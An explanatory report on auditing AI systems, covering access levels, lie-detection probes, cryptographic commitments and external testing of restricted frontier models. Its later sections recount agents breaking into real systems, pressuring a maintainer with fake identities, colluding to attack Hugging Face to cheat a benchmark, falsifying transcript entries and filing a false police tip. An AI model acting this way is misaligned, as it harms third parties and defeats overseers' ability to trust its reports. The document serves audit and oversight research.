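One response to this risk is to demand deeper access, but researchers disagree about how much access an audit needs. Cen and Alur argue that it needs at least black-box access, which lets an auditor run the same test on many systems, even after a developer changes a model's design, and reveals few trade secrets. They also consider software easier to audit than people. Recruiters who know about a test can misreport how they would treat candidates, whereas Cen and Alur say the results of querying an AI system are "guaranteed to be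 faithful" to its behaviour in practice.

Stephen Casper and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that queries alone cannot support a rigorous audit. An auditor can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so the audit can miss rare failures. Queries also cannot show whether a behavior comes from the model or from the filters around it. A developer who knows the test cases can change the outputs on those cases without fixing the underlying fault.

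Casper and colleagues want auditors to have white-box access, which lets them search for failures more efficiently and retrain the model slightly to bring out abilities it normally does not show. They also want "outside-the-box" access, meaning documentation, training data and the developer's own test results. To limit the risk of theft, they suggest letting auditors run any analysis on a model without being able to copy its weights.

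Cen and Alur's position is closer to that of Casper and colleagues than it sounds. In *AI Auditing and the Access Question*, an earlier draft of their paper, Cen and Alur accept that black-box tests cannot reveal developers' intentions or working practices, and that auditors often need grey-box or white-box access as well. The two groups differ more over what access auditors should have by default. Cen and Alur would start with queries and add access when a question requires it, partly because an audit tailored to each system's inner workings is hard to repeat on thousands of systems. Casper and colleagues would match the depth of access to the scrutiny the public expects.

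Cen and Alur's guarantee holds only if the queries reach the deployed system and nothing marks them as a test. Volkswagen's software, for example, behaved differently during emissions tests. Auditors with white-box access still need to check that they have the deployed model, because they could be given the weights of a different one.

### Three experiments on access, data and compute

Goyal and colleagues compared the benefit of deeper access with that of more data and more computing power. In each of three experiments, they trained a small neural network, called a probe, to do the auditor's job. They varied the probe's size, the number of queries or transcripts it received and its level of access to the model under audit. At the lowest level, the probe received only the model's output. The next level added the raw score or word probabilities behind the output. Further levels added the hidden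 layers, the intermediate calculations between input and output, starting with the layer closest to the output. The team ran every combination 64 times.

| | Fairness gap | Substituted answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How far apart are the model's average answers for two groups? | Did the developer report the answer to this input or to another one? | Is this reply a lie? |
| Models audited | 1,650 small yes-or-no classifiers | 1,500 small yes-or-no classifiers | Four open language models of 24 to 72 billion parameters |
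| Data | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model |
| Size of probe, in parameters | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |

In the first experiment, the team trained each classifier on its own invented population, rewarding or penalising unequal treatment to different degrees so that the gaps varied widely. The probe then estimated the gaps of classifiers it had not been trained on. Unless the probe was very small, more queries cut its average error by 0.04 to 0.10, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible gap. A larger probe cut the error by 0.02 to 0.10, and deeper access cut it by at most about 0.03.

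Access mattered little because a fairness gap is the difference between two averages of the outputs, and the auditor already has the outputs. The main difficulty is sampling error. If each group gets a yes about half the time, comparing the averages estimates the gap with a standard error of 0.5 from four queries and 0.1 from 100. The probe could improve on this because it had learned from more than 1,000 other classifiers.

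The second experiment simulated a developer who answers a query with the model's response to a different input, chosen so that the answer is wrong but plausible. The team measured how well the probe detected these substitutions by its AUROC, the probability that it gives a random substituted answer a higher suspicion score than a random honest one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

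With outputs alone, the AUROC stayed at about 0.50 regardless of the probe's size or number of queries. "Yes" is a possible answer to any input, so an auditor cannot recognise a wrong "yes" without already knowing what the model would have answered. On average, the raw score raised the AUROC by 0.08, the last hidden layer by 0.06 and the first hidden layer by 0.05, which still left it below 0.7. The first layer probably helped because it retains details of the input that later layers discard. These figures depend on how carefully the developer cheats. When the team chose the substitutes more crudely, the raw score was enough for almost perfect detection.

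The third experiment used existing transcripts in which language models judged whether simple statements, such as "Bishkek is a city", were true. In some, the model was instructed to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model answered a question incorrectly with those instructions but correctly without them. The probe's input included the question and the reply but not the instructions.

Averaged over the four models, the AUROC was 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layer, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer. Each further layer added 0.01 or less. Results differed widely between models. With only the text of the replies, the AUROC was 0.91 for Google's Gemma but 0.78 for Mistral's model.

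The team then tested the same probes on three other kinds of lie, such as denying knowledge to a user who states a harmful purpose. With all the data and full access, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and for one kind of lie it was close to 0.5. More training data usually made these results slightly worse. The probes had probably learned to recognise the effects of an instruction to lie, which were mostly absent from the new cases.

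The results support Cen and Alur on fairness gaps and Casper and colleagues on substituted answers. The results on lies support a middle position, because one hidden layer gave almost all the benefit.

All these experiments began with query access, which the evaluators of many systems lack, and the small classifiers had only five inputs each. The exact figures therefore do not apply to audits without query access, but the reasons behind them do. A paired test estimates a difference between two averages, so adding pairs will usually improve it more than seeing the software would. An outsider who receives a plausible table of decisions is in the same position as a probe that sees only "yes" or "no". Nothing in the table shows whether the live system produced it, and a longer table from the same owner would not help. Unlike the probe, which judged each answer on its own, an outsider can look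 for a second source. The results on lies suggest that evaluators who screen chat logs automatically should test a detector on kinds of deception it was not trained to find.

### Unannounced tests and independent channels

Paired tests and sock-puppet audits have an advantage over any test the system's owner arranges because they are unannounced. A regulator can gain some of this advantage by choosing its test cases late, drawing them at random from a large pool and sending some through ordinary accounts. A week after accusing Volkswagen of using software to cheat on emissions tests, the EPA said it would add screening for such software to its oversight of carmakers.

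Unpredictable tests make results harder to compare because each company faces different cases. They also give a company more grounds to dispute a bad result. A regulator can reduce both problems by using a fixed, published set of cases to compare companies and a secret, changing set to check them. If a company does much better on the published set than on the secret one, the regulator should investigate whether the company has tuned its system to the published set.

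The regulator can also compare two channels, as the emissions researchers did. Suppose it sends 1,000 cases through an interface the company provides and 1,000 similar cases through ordinary accounts, and gets harmful replies to 2% of the first set and 6% of the second. The standard error of the difference is about 0.9 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain the four-point gap. But the two channels may run different versions, or ordinary accounts may get personalised answers. To rule out these explanations, the regulator needs the version and settings behind each channel. It should also send the same cases twice through one channel to see how much the answers vary when nothing else changes.

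Testing through two channels roughly doubles the cost, and it works only if the channels are independent. If the system's owner can recognise the tester in both, the results may agree and both be wrong. For a platform's feed, data donated by real users can serve as the second channel, because the platform did not know when it showed them the feed that they would share the data. A fraud-scoring system that only officials can run has no public channel, so the evaluator has to check the records instead.

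### Tracing records to their source

Financial auditors check records in two directions, and an evaluator could do the same with a table of benefit decisions. The evaluator would first compare random rows with the original case files to see whether the rows are accurate. The evaluator would then draw random cases from another source, such as the post room's log of decision letters, and look for them in the table, because the first check cannot reveal missing cases.

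The evaluator has to draw both samples, because the owner could choose favorable files. If the owner has left out 5% of cases, a random sample of 60 letters has a 95% chance of including at least one omitted case. If the owner has left out 1%, the same chance requires about 300 letters. At 20 minutes per file, checking 300 files takes 100 hours of skilled work, and the evaluator needs permission to see personal data.

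Tracing evidence back to its source is only as reliable as the source itself. The best sources are outside the system owner's control, such as letters that claimants kept or copies of their data that they obtained through access rights. Tracing proves little if the system writes its own source records, because an AI agent that can edit its transcript can falsify the original.

An evaluator who has both a model file and old decisions can score the old cases again to test whether that model produced those decisions. A fixed model like Rotterdam's should reproduce every score exactly if it receives the same inputs. Language models often give different answers to the same question, so a mismatch is harder to interpret.

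### What X's published code leaves unproved

A company can also publish its code, as X did with much of its recommendation system in 2023 and again in 2025. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) examined the 2025 version, which has about 615,000 lines. They started with the code that assembles a user's feed and traced each decision back to the data and models behind it. They recorded 13 dead ends, where the running code depended on something X had not published.

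The parts missing from the published code decide most of what users see. The code calls a ranking model that predicts 15 kinds of engagement, such as likes and replies, but does not include it. The system then computes a weighted sum of these predictions, and all 30 weights in the code default to zero. With those defaults, every post would get the same base score, so X must be using other values, which it has not published. The code also cuts the score of a reply from someone the user does not follow to about 56% of its original value, but X can change that setting without changing the code.

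An outsider cannot tell from X's 2025 code whether paid verification raises a post's score, lowers it or has no effect. The 2023 code multiplied paying authors' scores by four for their followers and by two for everyone else. The 2025 code no longer applies those multipliers, but the ranking model still receives the author's verification status. To find out its effect, Bekavac and Mayer suggest asking X to run a paired test on the model itself, scoring matched posts with the status switched on and off.

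Published code can also mislead by including too much. X's 2025 release contains old code that the current feed never runs. That code refers to 36 settings that the release does not define, and an auditor who did not check whether it still runs would have counted them as further dead ends.

Outsiders cannot confirm that the published code is the code X runs. Elon Musk said in 2023 that X would update its algorithm every 24 to 48 hours, but X substantially updated the published code only twice after its first release. In January 2026 X published a separate, rewritten version, which the audit did not cover. Even with current code, an auditor would need both X's language model, Grok, and its stored labels. Grok can label posts as spam or low quality, and running it again on the same post may give a different label.

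Bekavac and Mayer ask X to publish the settings it uses, descriptions of Grok's instructions and accuracy, and a list of the active code. They also want each release to match a dated version of the live system. These steps would make the code far more informative, but outsiders would still have to trust that X had published the version it was using.

### Commitments and proofs

Cryptography can replace some of that trust. A company can commit to a model by running the model file and a secret random number through a function that produces a short fingerprint, then publishing the fingerprint. Nobody can recover the model from the fingerprint, and in practice the company cannot find a different file that matches it. If the company later shows an auditor a model, the auditor can check that it is the one the company committed to. This takes very little computation, but it does not prove that customers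 get their answers from that model.

Linking the fingerprint to the answers requires a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a particular model produced a particular answer to a particular input without revealing the weights. In *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024), Suppakit Waiwitlikhit, Daniel Kang and colleagues demonstrated such audits on image classifiers and simple recommendation systems. Proofs for language models are slow to produce. In *zkLLM* (2024), Haochen Sun and colleagues reported that a proof for a 13-billion-parameter model took just under 15 minutes. At that rate, proving 30,000 answers one after another would take about 310 days. Faster methods have appeared since, but frontier models are also much larger.

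An auditor can save time by asking for proofs of only some answers. The company first delivers all its answers, and the auditor then picks at random which ones it must prove. If the company substituted 1% of its answers, 300 proofs have a 95% chance of exposing at least one substitution. At 15 minutes each, they take 75 hours. To cover real decisions as well as test queries, the auditor has to draw the sample from live cases, using records that the affected people hold.

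Secure hardware is an alternative that takes less computation. Some chips can sign a statement of exactly which software and model they have loaded, which slows the system only slightly. The auditor then has to trust the chip's maker and assume that nobody has broken the chip's protections. An independent body could also hold a copy of the committed model and run a sample of live cases through it. This requires no new mathematics, but it creates another copy that could be stolen.

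All these methods require the company's cooperation. A commitment also has to cover everything that affects the output. If it covers the model but not the filters, the instructions added to each query or the cut-off for a decision, the company can change the results without breaking the commitment. Each update requires a new commitment. Even a complete commitment would not have exposed Volkswagen, because the same software ran in the laboratory and on the road. An AI model that can detect tests would also pass, so an auditor who has proved which model is in use still needs tests that the model cannot distinguish from ordinary use.

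## Testing restricted and internal-only frontier models from outside

Paired tests and sock-puppet audits work on systems that anyone can apply to or open an account with. Many frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, are less open. Some are in restricted deployment, meaning the developer releases them only to selected customers, partners or government bodies. Others are in internal-only deployment, meaning nobody outside the company can use them.

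### How these models differ from public ones

Kwon and Casper compare internal deployment with release to customers. Developers usually train public models to refuse harmful requests and run them behind content filters, but their own staff may use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. Internal models can also have permissions that no customer would get, such as permission to read the company's private code, run programs on its servers, start training runs and use other AI systems. Some employees can also change the models' instructions.

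Internal models can also change faster than public ones. Customers want a stable product, so public models come in distinct versions. A developer can retrain an internal model continuously on its own code or split it into several variants. An internal model may have no launch date, because it can move gradually from experiments to everyday work. Outsiders have no user reports or press coverage to go on, so they learn about internal models mainly from what the company discloses.

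Restricted deployment falls between the two:

| | Public release | Restricted deployment | Internal-only deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | Refusal training and filters | Sometimes fewer, for approved purposes | Often fewer; some versions comply with any request |
| Permissions | Limited by the public interface | Limited by the interface and by what the customer connects | May include the company's code, servers and training runs |
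| Pace of change | Distinct versions | Usually distinct versions | Can be continuous, with several variants at once |
| Visible signals | Users, researchers, press, competitors | Approved users, if they are free to talk | Company disclosures and traces left on other people's systems |

### Who has tested Claude Mythos

Anthropic restricts its Claude Mythos models because they are good enough at hacking and biology to be dangerous if misused. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, security teams can apply for the current version through a Cyber Verification Program, and life scientists through a Life Sciences Verification Program. Anthropic sells the same underlying model to the public as Claude Fable 5.2, with safeguards that block or limit its use in risky areas. About 200 organisations had access to Mythos in June 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos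 Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026), but Anthropic declined to name the newest 150.

Most of these organisations want to find flaws in their own software rather than evaluate the model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has published a detailed outside test. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of hacking exercises in July 2026, 43 of them with Mythos 5. AISI gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, and Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions. In the most serious case, an agent created fake identities to pressure the maintainer of an open-source project into accepting malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

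At least two other outside bodies have taken part in testing Mythos 5. Cornelißen reported that the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing it by September. Before release, Anthropic also ran hacking evaluations on it that involved an outside partner. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding with the partner left the test environment connected to the internet, and the models broke into real systems. Anthropic has since released two newer versions, and its page on Mythos 5.2 names no outside testers.

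Outside testers often get little time before a release. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects the published figures, which miclchen gathered with an AI model's help and checked in part. AISI had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 before its release in February 2026. Apollo Research, an evaluation group, gave no formal assessment of that model because the necessary experiments would have taken too long to develop. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most such evaluations. Testers may also receive an earlier version of the model than customers get.

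### Paired tests through approved users

Approved users can send a restricted model any request they like, so in principle they could run paired tests. A tester could also test the access decision itself this way, for example by submitting pairs of applications from organisations that are alike except for their country and comparing the approval rates.

Identity checks make paired testing with invented applicants nearly impossible. A fake hospital that asks for a model with advanced hacking skills looks just like an attacker, and the company would be right to reject it. The test would also need many applications. If one applicant is approved and the other rejected in 30% of pairs, the formula used for hiring tests requires 59 pairs, or 118 applications, for an 80% chance of detecting a 20-point gap in approval rates. Anthropic had only about 200 approved organisations in June, so its staff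 would probably notice that many. Real applicants could pool their decision letters instead, though those who feel unfairly rejected would be the most likely to take part. The company's own table of applications and decisions would be much better evidence.

Testing whether the safeguards treat approved users alike is more practical. Suppose a hospital and a bank each send the same 500 requests, and the model refuses 40 only when the hospital sends them and 20 only when the bank does. McNemar's statistic is (40 − 20)² / 60, or about 6.7, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the result applies only to those two accounts. To draw conclusions about hospitals and banks in general, the test would need more of each, because sending more requests from the same two accounts would not help.

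Counting refusals can also miss unequal treatment. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it deliberately weakened some answers to requests for help with developing frontier AI. It disclosed the practice in the documentation but did not tell the user when it happened. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. After criticism, Anthropic called the secrecy a mistake and made the restriction visible, according to the website Noqta.

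A tester who sent 1,000 ordinary requests to the original Fable 5 could expect 0.3 weakened answers, and nothing would identify them as weakened. Paired requests would have been far more efficient. The tester could send the same programming problem twice, described once as part of a project to train a large language model and once as part of a weather model. Graders would then score both answers without knowing which description each one went with. Anyone could have run this test on Fable 5, but only an approved user could have run it on Mythos.

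Security firms and university laboratories with access have the skills for such tests, and several could combine their results. Some customers can also reach the model indirectly. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, from Anthropic, announced that business customers could run Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws. A customer could submit two copies of a program that differ only in the language of their comments, and compare the flaws Claude Security reports in each. That would test the whole product, including any processing around the model.

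An approved organisation still has reasons not to test. It may need the model for its work and could lose access by using it outside its approved purpose. A contract can also limit what the organisation publishes or forbid it to send requests for someone else. The organisation cannot easily keep the test secret either, because Anthropic by default retains Mythos data for 30 days for safety monitoring, so the test requests would have to look like ordinary work.

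### Public models as substitutes

Outsiders have no approved users of an internal-only model to ask, and the closest they can get is to test a related public model. For the results to carry over, the two models need the same or nearly the same weights. The safeguards, instructions, tools and tasks must also match. If the internal model can run programs on company servers and the public one can only write text, a test of the public model will miss everything that depends on running those programs.

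Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 share an underlying model but have different safeguards, so comparing them shows how much safeguards can affect results. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Mythos scored 75.3% and Fable 74.6%. Anthropic attributes such gaps to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervene. Fable is therefore a good substitute for Mythos on most scientific work, but a poor one on hacking, where the safeguards intervene much more. AISI can switch the filters off, so it could run the same tasks with and without them and publish the difference. Other testers would then know which results from public models they can apply to less restricted ones.

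Dangerous behavior in a public model is better evidence about a related internal model than safe behavior is. If a public model breaks into a server despite its safeguards, a version with the same weights and fewer safeguards probably can too. If the public model never does so, its filters may have stopped it. Either result becomes less informative as the company retrains the internal version. Sometimes outsiders cannot identify a suitable public model to test instead, as with the unreleased OpenAI model behind most of the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

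The tasks can be the hardest part for outsiders to reproduce. In July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, sent a false tip to a police website during internal work at Anthropic. Outsiders could use the same model but did not know its assignment, which was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Now that Anthropic has described the assignment, a researcher could build harmless copies of sensitive forms, give Haiku the same assignment and count how often it submits a form.

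### Rare acts and the number of tasks

Discrimination audits compare averages, and even a small gap, like the 2.1 points that Kline and colleagues found, is serious because it affects a great many applications. With a frontier model, the worry is more often that it will do something very harmful in rare cases, such as attacking a hospital's computers. It could do this even if its average behaviour were excellent.

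Suppose a model commits such an act once in 100,000 tasks. A tester would need to observe about 300,000 tasks for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. As with the Commission's queries, that figure is 3 divided by the act's probability. The hiring test needed 690 pairs, or 1,380 applications, to detect a four-point gap. Observing 1,380 tasks would give a 1.4% chance of seeing the act.

If each task takes ten minutes and the tester runs 100 at a time, 300,000 tasks take about three weeks. In three days of continuous testing, the tester would complete 43,200 tasks and have a 35% chance of seeing the act. Cost is also an obstacle, because developers charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word. At the listed prices for Mythos 5.2, a task that uses 200,000 tokens of input and 20,000 of output costs $2.40, so 300,000 tasks cost $720,000.

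These figures assume the tester recognises every such act. If reviewers catch only half of them, the tester needs 600,000 tasks. Automated screening reduces the number of tasks people must review but produces false alarms. A screen that wrongly flags one harmless task in 1,000 would raise about 300 false alarms in 300,000 tasks, compared with an expected three real cases.

Checking whether an update has made the model safer is harder still. If the update cuts the rate from one in 100,000 to one in 200,000, testers need to run about 4.7 million tasks on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the 5% significance level. Outside testers can rarely run that many, but a company can see that many in ordinary use. If its staff and customers give the model ten million tasks a month, the model would commit about 100 harmful acts a month at the original rate.

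Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 141,000 transcripts from hacking evaluations in which the model might have reached the internet. Anthropic found three break-ins, or about one per 47,000 transcripts. At that rate, an outsider who watched 1,000 runs would have had about a 2% chance of seeing one. The rate would not apply to other uses, because the break-ins happened in evaluations that should have been offline.

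Testers can make rare acts more common by choosing conditions that provoke them. AISI did this when it deliberately allowed internet access and removed the filters, and accidentally misconfigured some tasks so that they seemed impossible to solve within the rules. Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in nine of its 43 runs. This shows that the model can take such actions, but AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely they are elsewhere. The runs were also not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. The calculation above assumes that tasks are independent, so it can be badly wrong when agents help each other.

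### Harm to third parties as evidence

An agent with internet access can leave traces on other people's systems. The owners can study what the agent did there without access to the model, so their records are outcome data that the developer does not control. Two incidents from 2026 show how well this works.

In the early hours of 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of public models broke into an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics while researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the timeline. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, the company emailed a government inbox meant for security tips from the public. Staff at Services Australia, which runs Medicare, saw the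 email about 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office heard nine days after it was sent. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reports that the prime minister announced the breach on 24 September and said that no personal information was believed to have been accessed.

Haiku submitted its false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police on 18 July. Anthropic told the police 81 days later, on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The police had not known about the tip. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that they then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them.

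In both cases the affected organization had evidence of the act for more than 11 weeks but learned about it only from the AI company. Break-ins by Anthropic's models followed the same pattern. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic is second major AI company to reveal its systems hacked other firms* (2026) reported that the models had hacked three outside companies "undetected". Anthropic's first scan missed a fourth break-in, which happened in January and was not discovered until August. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

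A victim who notices an attack may not be able to trace it to a particular model. The maintainer who rejected the malicious code in AISI's test could see that something was wrong, but the agent used invented identities and an anonymity network, so only AISI could connect the activity to Mythos 5. If every request carried a label identifying the agent, website owners could find such cases sooner by searching their own logs. A deceptive agent might leave the label off, so the developer's network would have to add it.

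Public accounts are also incomplete. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) leaves out the names of the affected organisations and some details of each case, at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. This is sensible, but it stops outsiders from checking the account with them. Cross (2026), in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site*, nevertheless identified one website as the State Department's. Agents had sent it 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. Other cases stay uncertain for longer. Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*, reported that the OpenAI agents might have compromised three other Australian government systems.

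A list of known incidents does not give a rate, because outsiders do not know how many tasks the agents carried out or how many incidents went undetected. If victims and companies discovered incidents independently, outsiders could estimate the total from the overlap between their lists. Suppose victims found ten, the company found 20, and five were on both lists. The company would have found half of the victims' cases, so its 20 would be about half of all incidents, and the total would be about 40. Neither the Medicare portal's operators nor the Philadelphia police found anything independently, so these cases provide no overlap for such an estimate.

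Better containment will leave outsiders with less evidence of harmful model behavior. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects when a model tries to break out of a test environment, blocks the action and alerts a person. This protects third parties, but it also means that only Anthropic has a record of the attempt. A fall in the number of victims could mean that models attempt fewer harmful acts or that the company stops more of them.

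When the victim is a public body, outsiders have another way to get records. The Medicare timeline comes from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government released in November after a senator asked for them. Journalists could file records requests for server logs and correspondence with any other agency whose website an agent has misused. Those records would show the incident from the victim's side, but they wouldn't include the agent's instructions or reasoning. The three companies that Anthropic's models hacked can keep their logs private.

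## Judging an internal-only model from its records

An AI company that runs its own agents usually keeps a transcript of each run, including the agent's instructions, the commands it gave, the results and often its chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it acts). Reviewers can use these transcripts to judge an internal-only model, much as they would use case files to judge a benefit agency. The transcripts can also include acts so rare that an outside tester would need to run hundreds of thousands of tasks to see one.

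### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent has to break into a program using one specified flaw. An estimated 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be broken into that way. OpenAI intended the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. Wijk and colleagues concluded that about 700 of these joined an attack on Hugging Face, mostly to learn how the benchmark would score them so that they could cheat on impossible tasks. About 95% of the attackers ran on an unreleased research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

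Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. On 29 July they agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and did OpenAI use them for real work or only for testing?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did the agents do, and in what order?
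4. How did they reason about it, and did their reasoning change?
5. Did they try to conceal what they did?
6. Did they work together, and how?
7. Did the benchmark itself contribute to the misbehaviour?

OpenAI asked for the last question, and the agreement excluded all others, including whether OpenAI's safeguards worked and how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI also set the dates, 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI reported that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May and continued to compromise its infrastructure after 13 July.

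The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could redact anything non-public except the scope and terms of the work. It allowed 30 word-for-word quotations from the agents' reasoning, down from more than 100 in the private version, and removed some details of how the research model was trained and used. The investigators stated at the top of their report that, apart from redactions marked in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

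### From 285 transcripts to 1,300

On the first visit, OpenAI gave the investigators about 80 transcripts, then about 200 more. It had selected them by searching for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web address. It also supplied the 1.2 million entries from the message board, which the investigators sorted into more than 70,000 messages and files. Over the three visits, the investigators interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

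The outside evaluators could use the message board to check whether the transcripts were complete, because every message should appear both on the board and in the transcript of the agent that wrote it. On their second visit, they drew 100 messages at random, excluding files, and searched the transcripts for the author of each. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and they traced only three of those. A more detailed search by OpenAI traced six. OpenAI then repeated the test with about 300 messages about the attack and traced 25% of them. Allowing for failed searches, it estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

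The larger sample was worth the extra work because the small one could not show whether most of the activity was missing. Six out of 15 is 40%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 16% to 68%. With 300 messages, the margin of error is about five percentage points.

OpenAI then invited the investigators back and gave them the 1,196 transcripts of ExploitGym runs from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the message board's location. Together with the earlier transcripts, some of which were also in this set, they now had about 1,300. Wijk and colleagues sampled another 100 messages. They traced 93 to the exact action that produced them, identified the likely author of six more, and could not trace one. They concluded that agents in the dataset had written well over 95% of the messages. They estimated that the transcripts captured a smaller share of the activity, a little over 90%, because many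 had gaps or stopped early.

One miss in 100 is consistent with a true figure as low as 95%. The test is also weak evidence about agents that posted rarely, because a random message probably comes from a prolific author. Suppose 100 agents had each posted one of the roughly 63,000 messages on the board. A sample of 100 messages would have only a 15% chance of including any of theirs, so the dataset would probably pass even if all 100 agents' transcripts were missing. Sampling agents' names from the board, instead of messages, would reduce this problem but would still miss agents that read the board without posting.

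OpenAI supplied both the messages and the transcripts, so a stricter test would start from records it did not control. Hugging Face had such records. Its forensic analysis counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. An investigator could draw actions at random from Hugging Face's logs and look for each one in the transcripts. Wijk and colleagues made one such comparison and found that the transcripts showed agents losing access on 13 July, the day Hugging Face said it had cut them off.

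### Falsified entries and an unreliable analyst

A complete set of transcripts can still be wrong. At least 96 of them, about 7%, contained entries that agents had falsified and that misreported what a command had done. The cases Wijk and colleagues found were all small and obvious tests, and the agents' reasoning suggested that the false entries were meant to fool the benchmark's scorer, not people. However, the automated search missed some cases that the investigators knew about from other work, and a more careful forgery would have been harder to spot.

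Agents could also have altered the message board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July, because by then they had gained administrator rights over the system that held it. The investigators thought material changes unlikely, because they saw agents try to delete messages but never saw an attempt succeed.

All of this was hard to check because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If the average was two million, or about 1.5 million words, one transcript would take 100 hours to read at 250 words a minute, and all 1,300 would take one person about 65 working years. The investigators therefore gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the public model that had taken part in the attack.

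Those agents produced well over 1,000 pages of analysis, with some serious errors. One left out a large amount of data when drafting a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. One summary did not make clear that an agent had disguised a malicious code change with an innocent description. Wijk and colleagues did not catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed. A model from another developer could have reread a sample of the transcripts as a partial check, though OpenAI might have objected to sending them to a competitor.

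Reading a random sample by hand would show how much the search had missed. If the investigators read 60 of the roughly 1,200 transcripts that the search had not flagged and found nothing falsified, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the unflagged transcripts, or at most about 60, contained falsified entries. But reading 60 transcripts at 100 hours each would take 6,000 hours. Reading random short passages would be feasible, but the investigators could easily miss a single forged line.

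The errors matter more for some findings than for others. Hugging Face independently confirmed that the attack happened, and the investigators could read the quoted messages themselves. Their finding that no agent alerted a human is weaker. An automated search found between three and six agents that considered alerting someone and none that did, so one overlooked passage could change that finding.

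### What critics and METR wanted instead

Critics objected that the team was too small and its scope too narrow, and that nobody outside OpenAI could run the model behind most of the attack. Some argued that a review is not independent if the company can redact it and decide whether to invite the reviewers again. They wanted something closer to an air-accident investigation, with access that the company cannot refuse.

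The complaint about dates is strong, because agents compromised more of OpenAI's own infrastructure after the period ended. The complaint that OpenAI controlled the evidence needs some qualification. After the first visit, OpenAI chose to publish sooner and state the gaps instead of assembling a fuller dataset. But it later confirmed with a larger sample that its first selection was inadequate, and replaced that selection.

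Wijk and colleagues disclosed that METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and that they worried their report might discourage developers from calling in outsiders after the next incident. They wrote that these incentives affected judgment calls during drafting and redaction, but that they stood by their conclusions. They also made some changes in response to OpenAI's comments on the report's emphasis and tone.

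METR had already proposed a broader investigation in July. According to The Decoder, it wants outsiders to establish the facts of an incident and then look for the cause. They would ask whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned fixes would remove the cause. They would need to run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data. Ideally, they would also retrain a model without some of that data to see whether its behaviour changed. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

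Six of the seven questions in the OpenAI investigation resemble ones in METR's proposal, but they cover what happened more than why it happened. OpenAI has since deactivated and encrypted the research model, so it would have to restore the model before anyone could test what else its agents might have done.

### Two assessments with different access

For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR did have access to internal models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let it test their most capable internal models and read the models' raw chains of thought. METR looked at whether agents used inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not have made it highly resistant to security measures.

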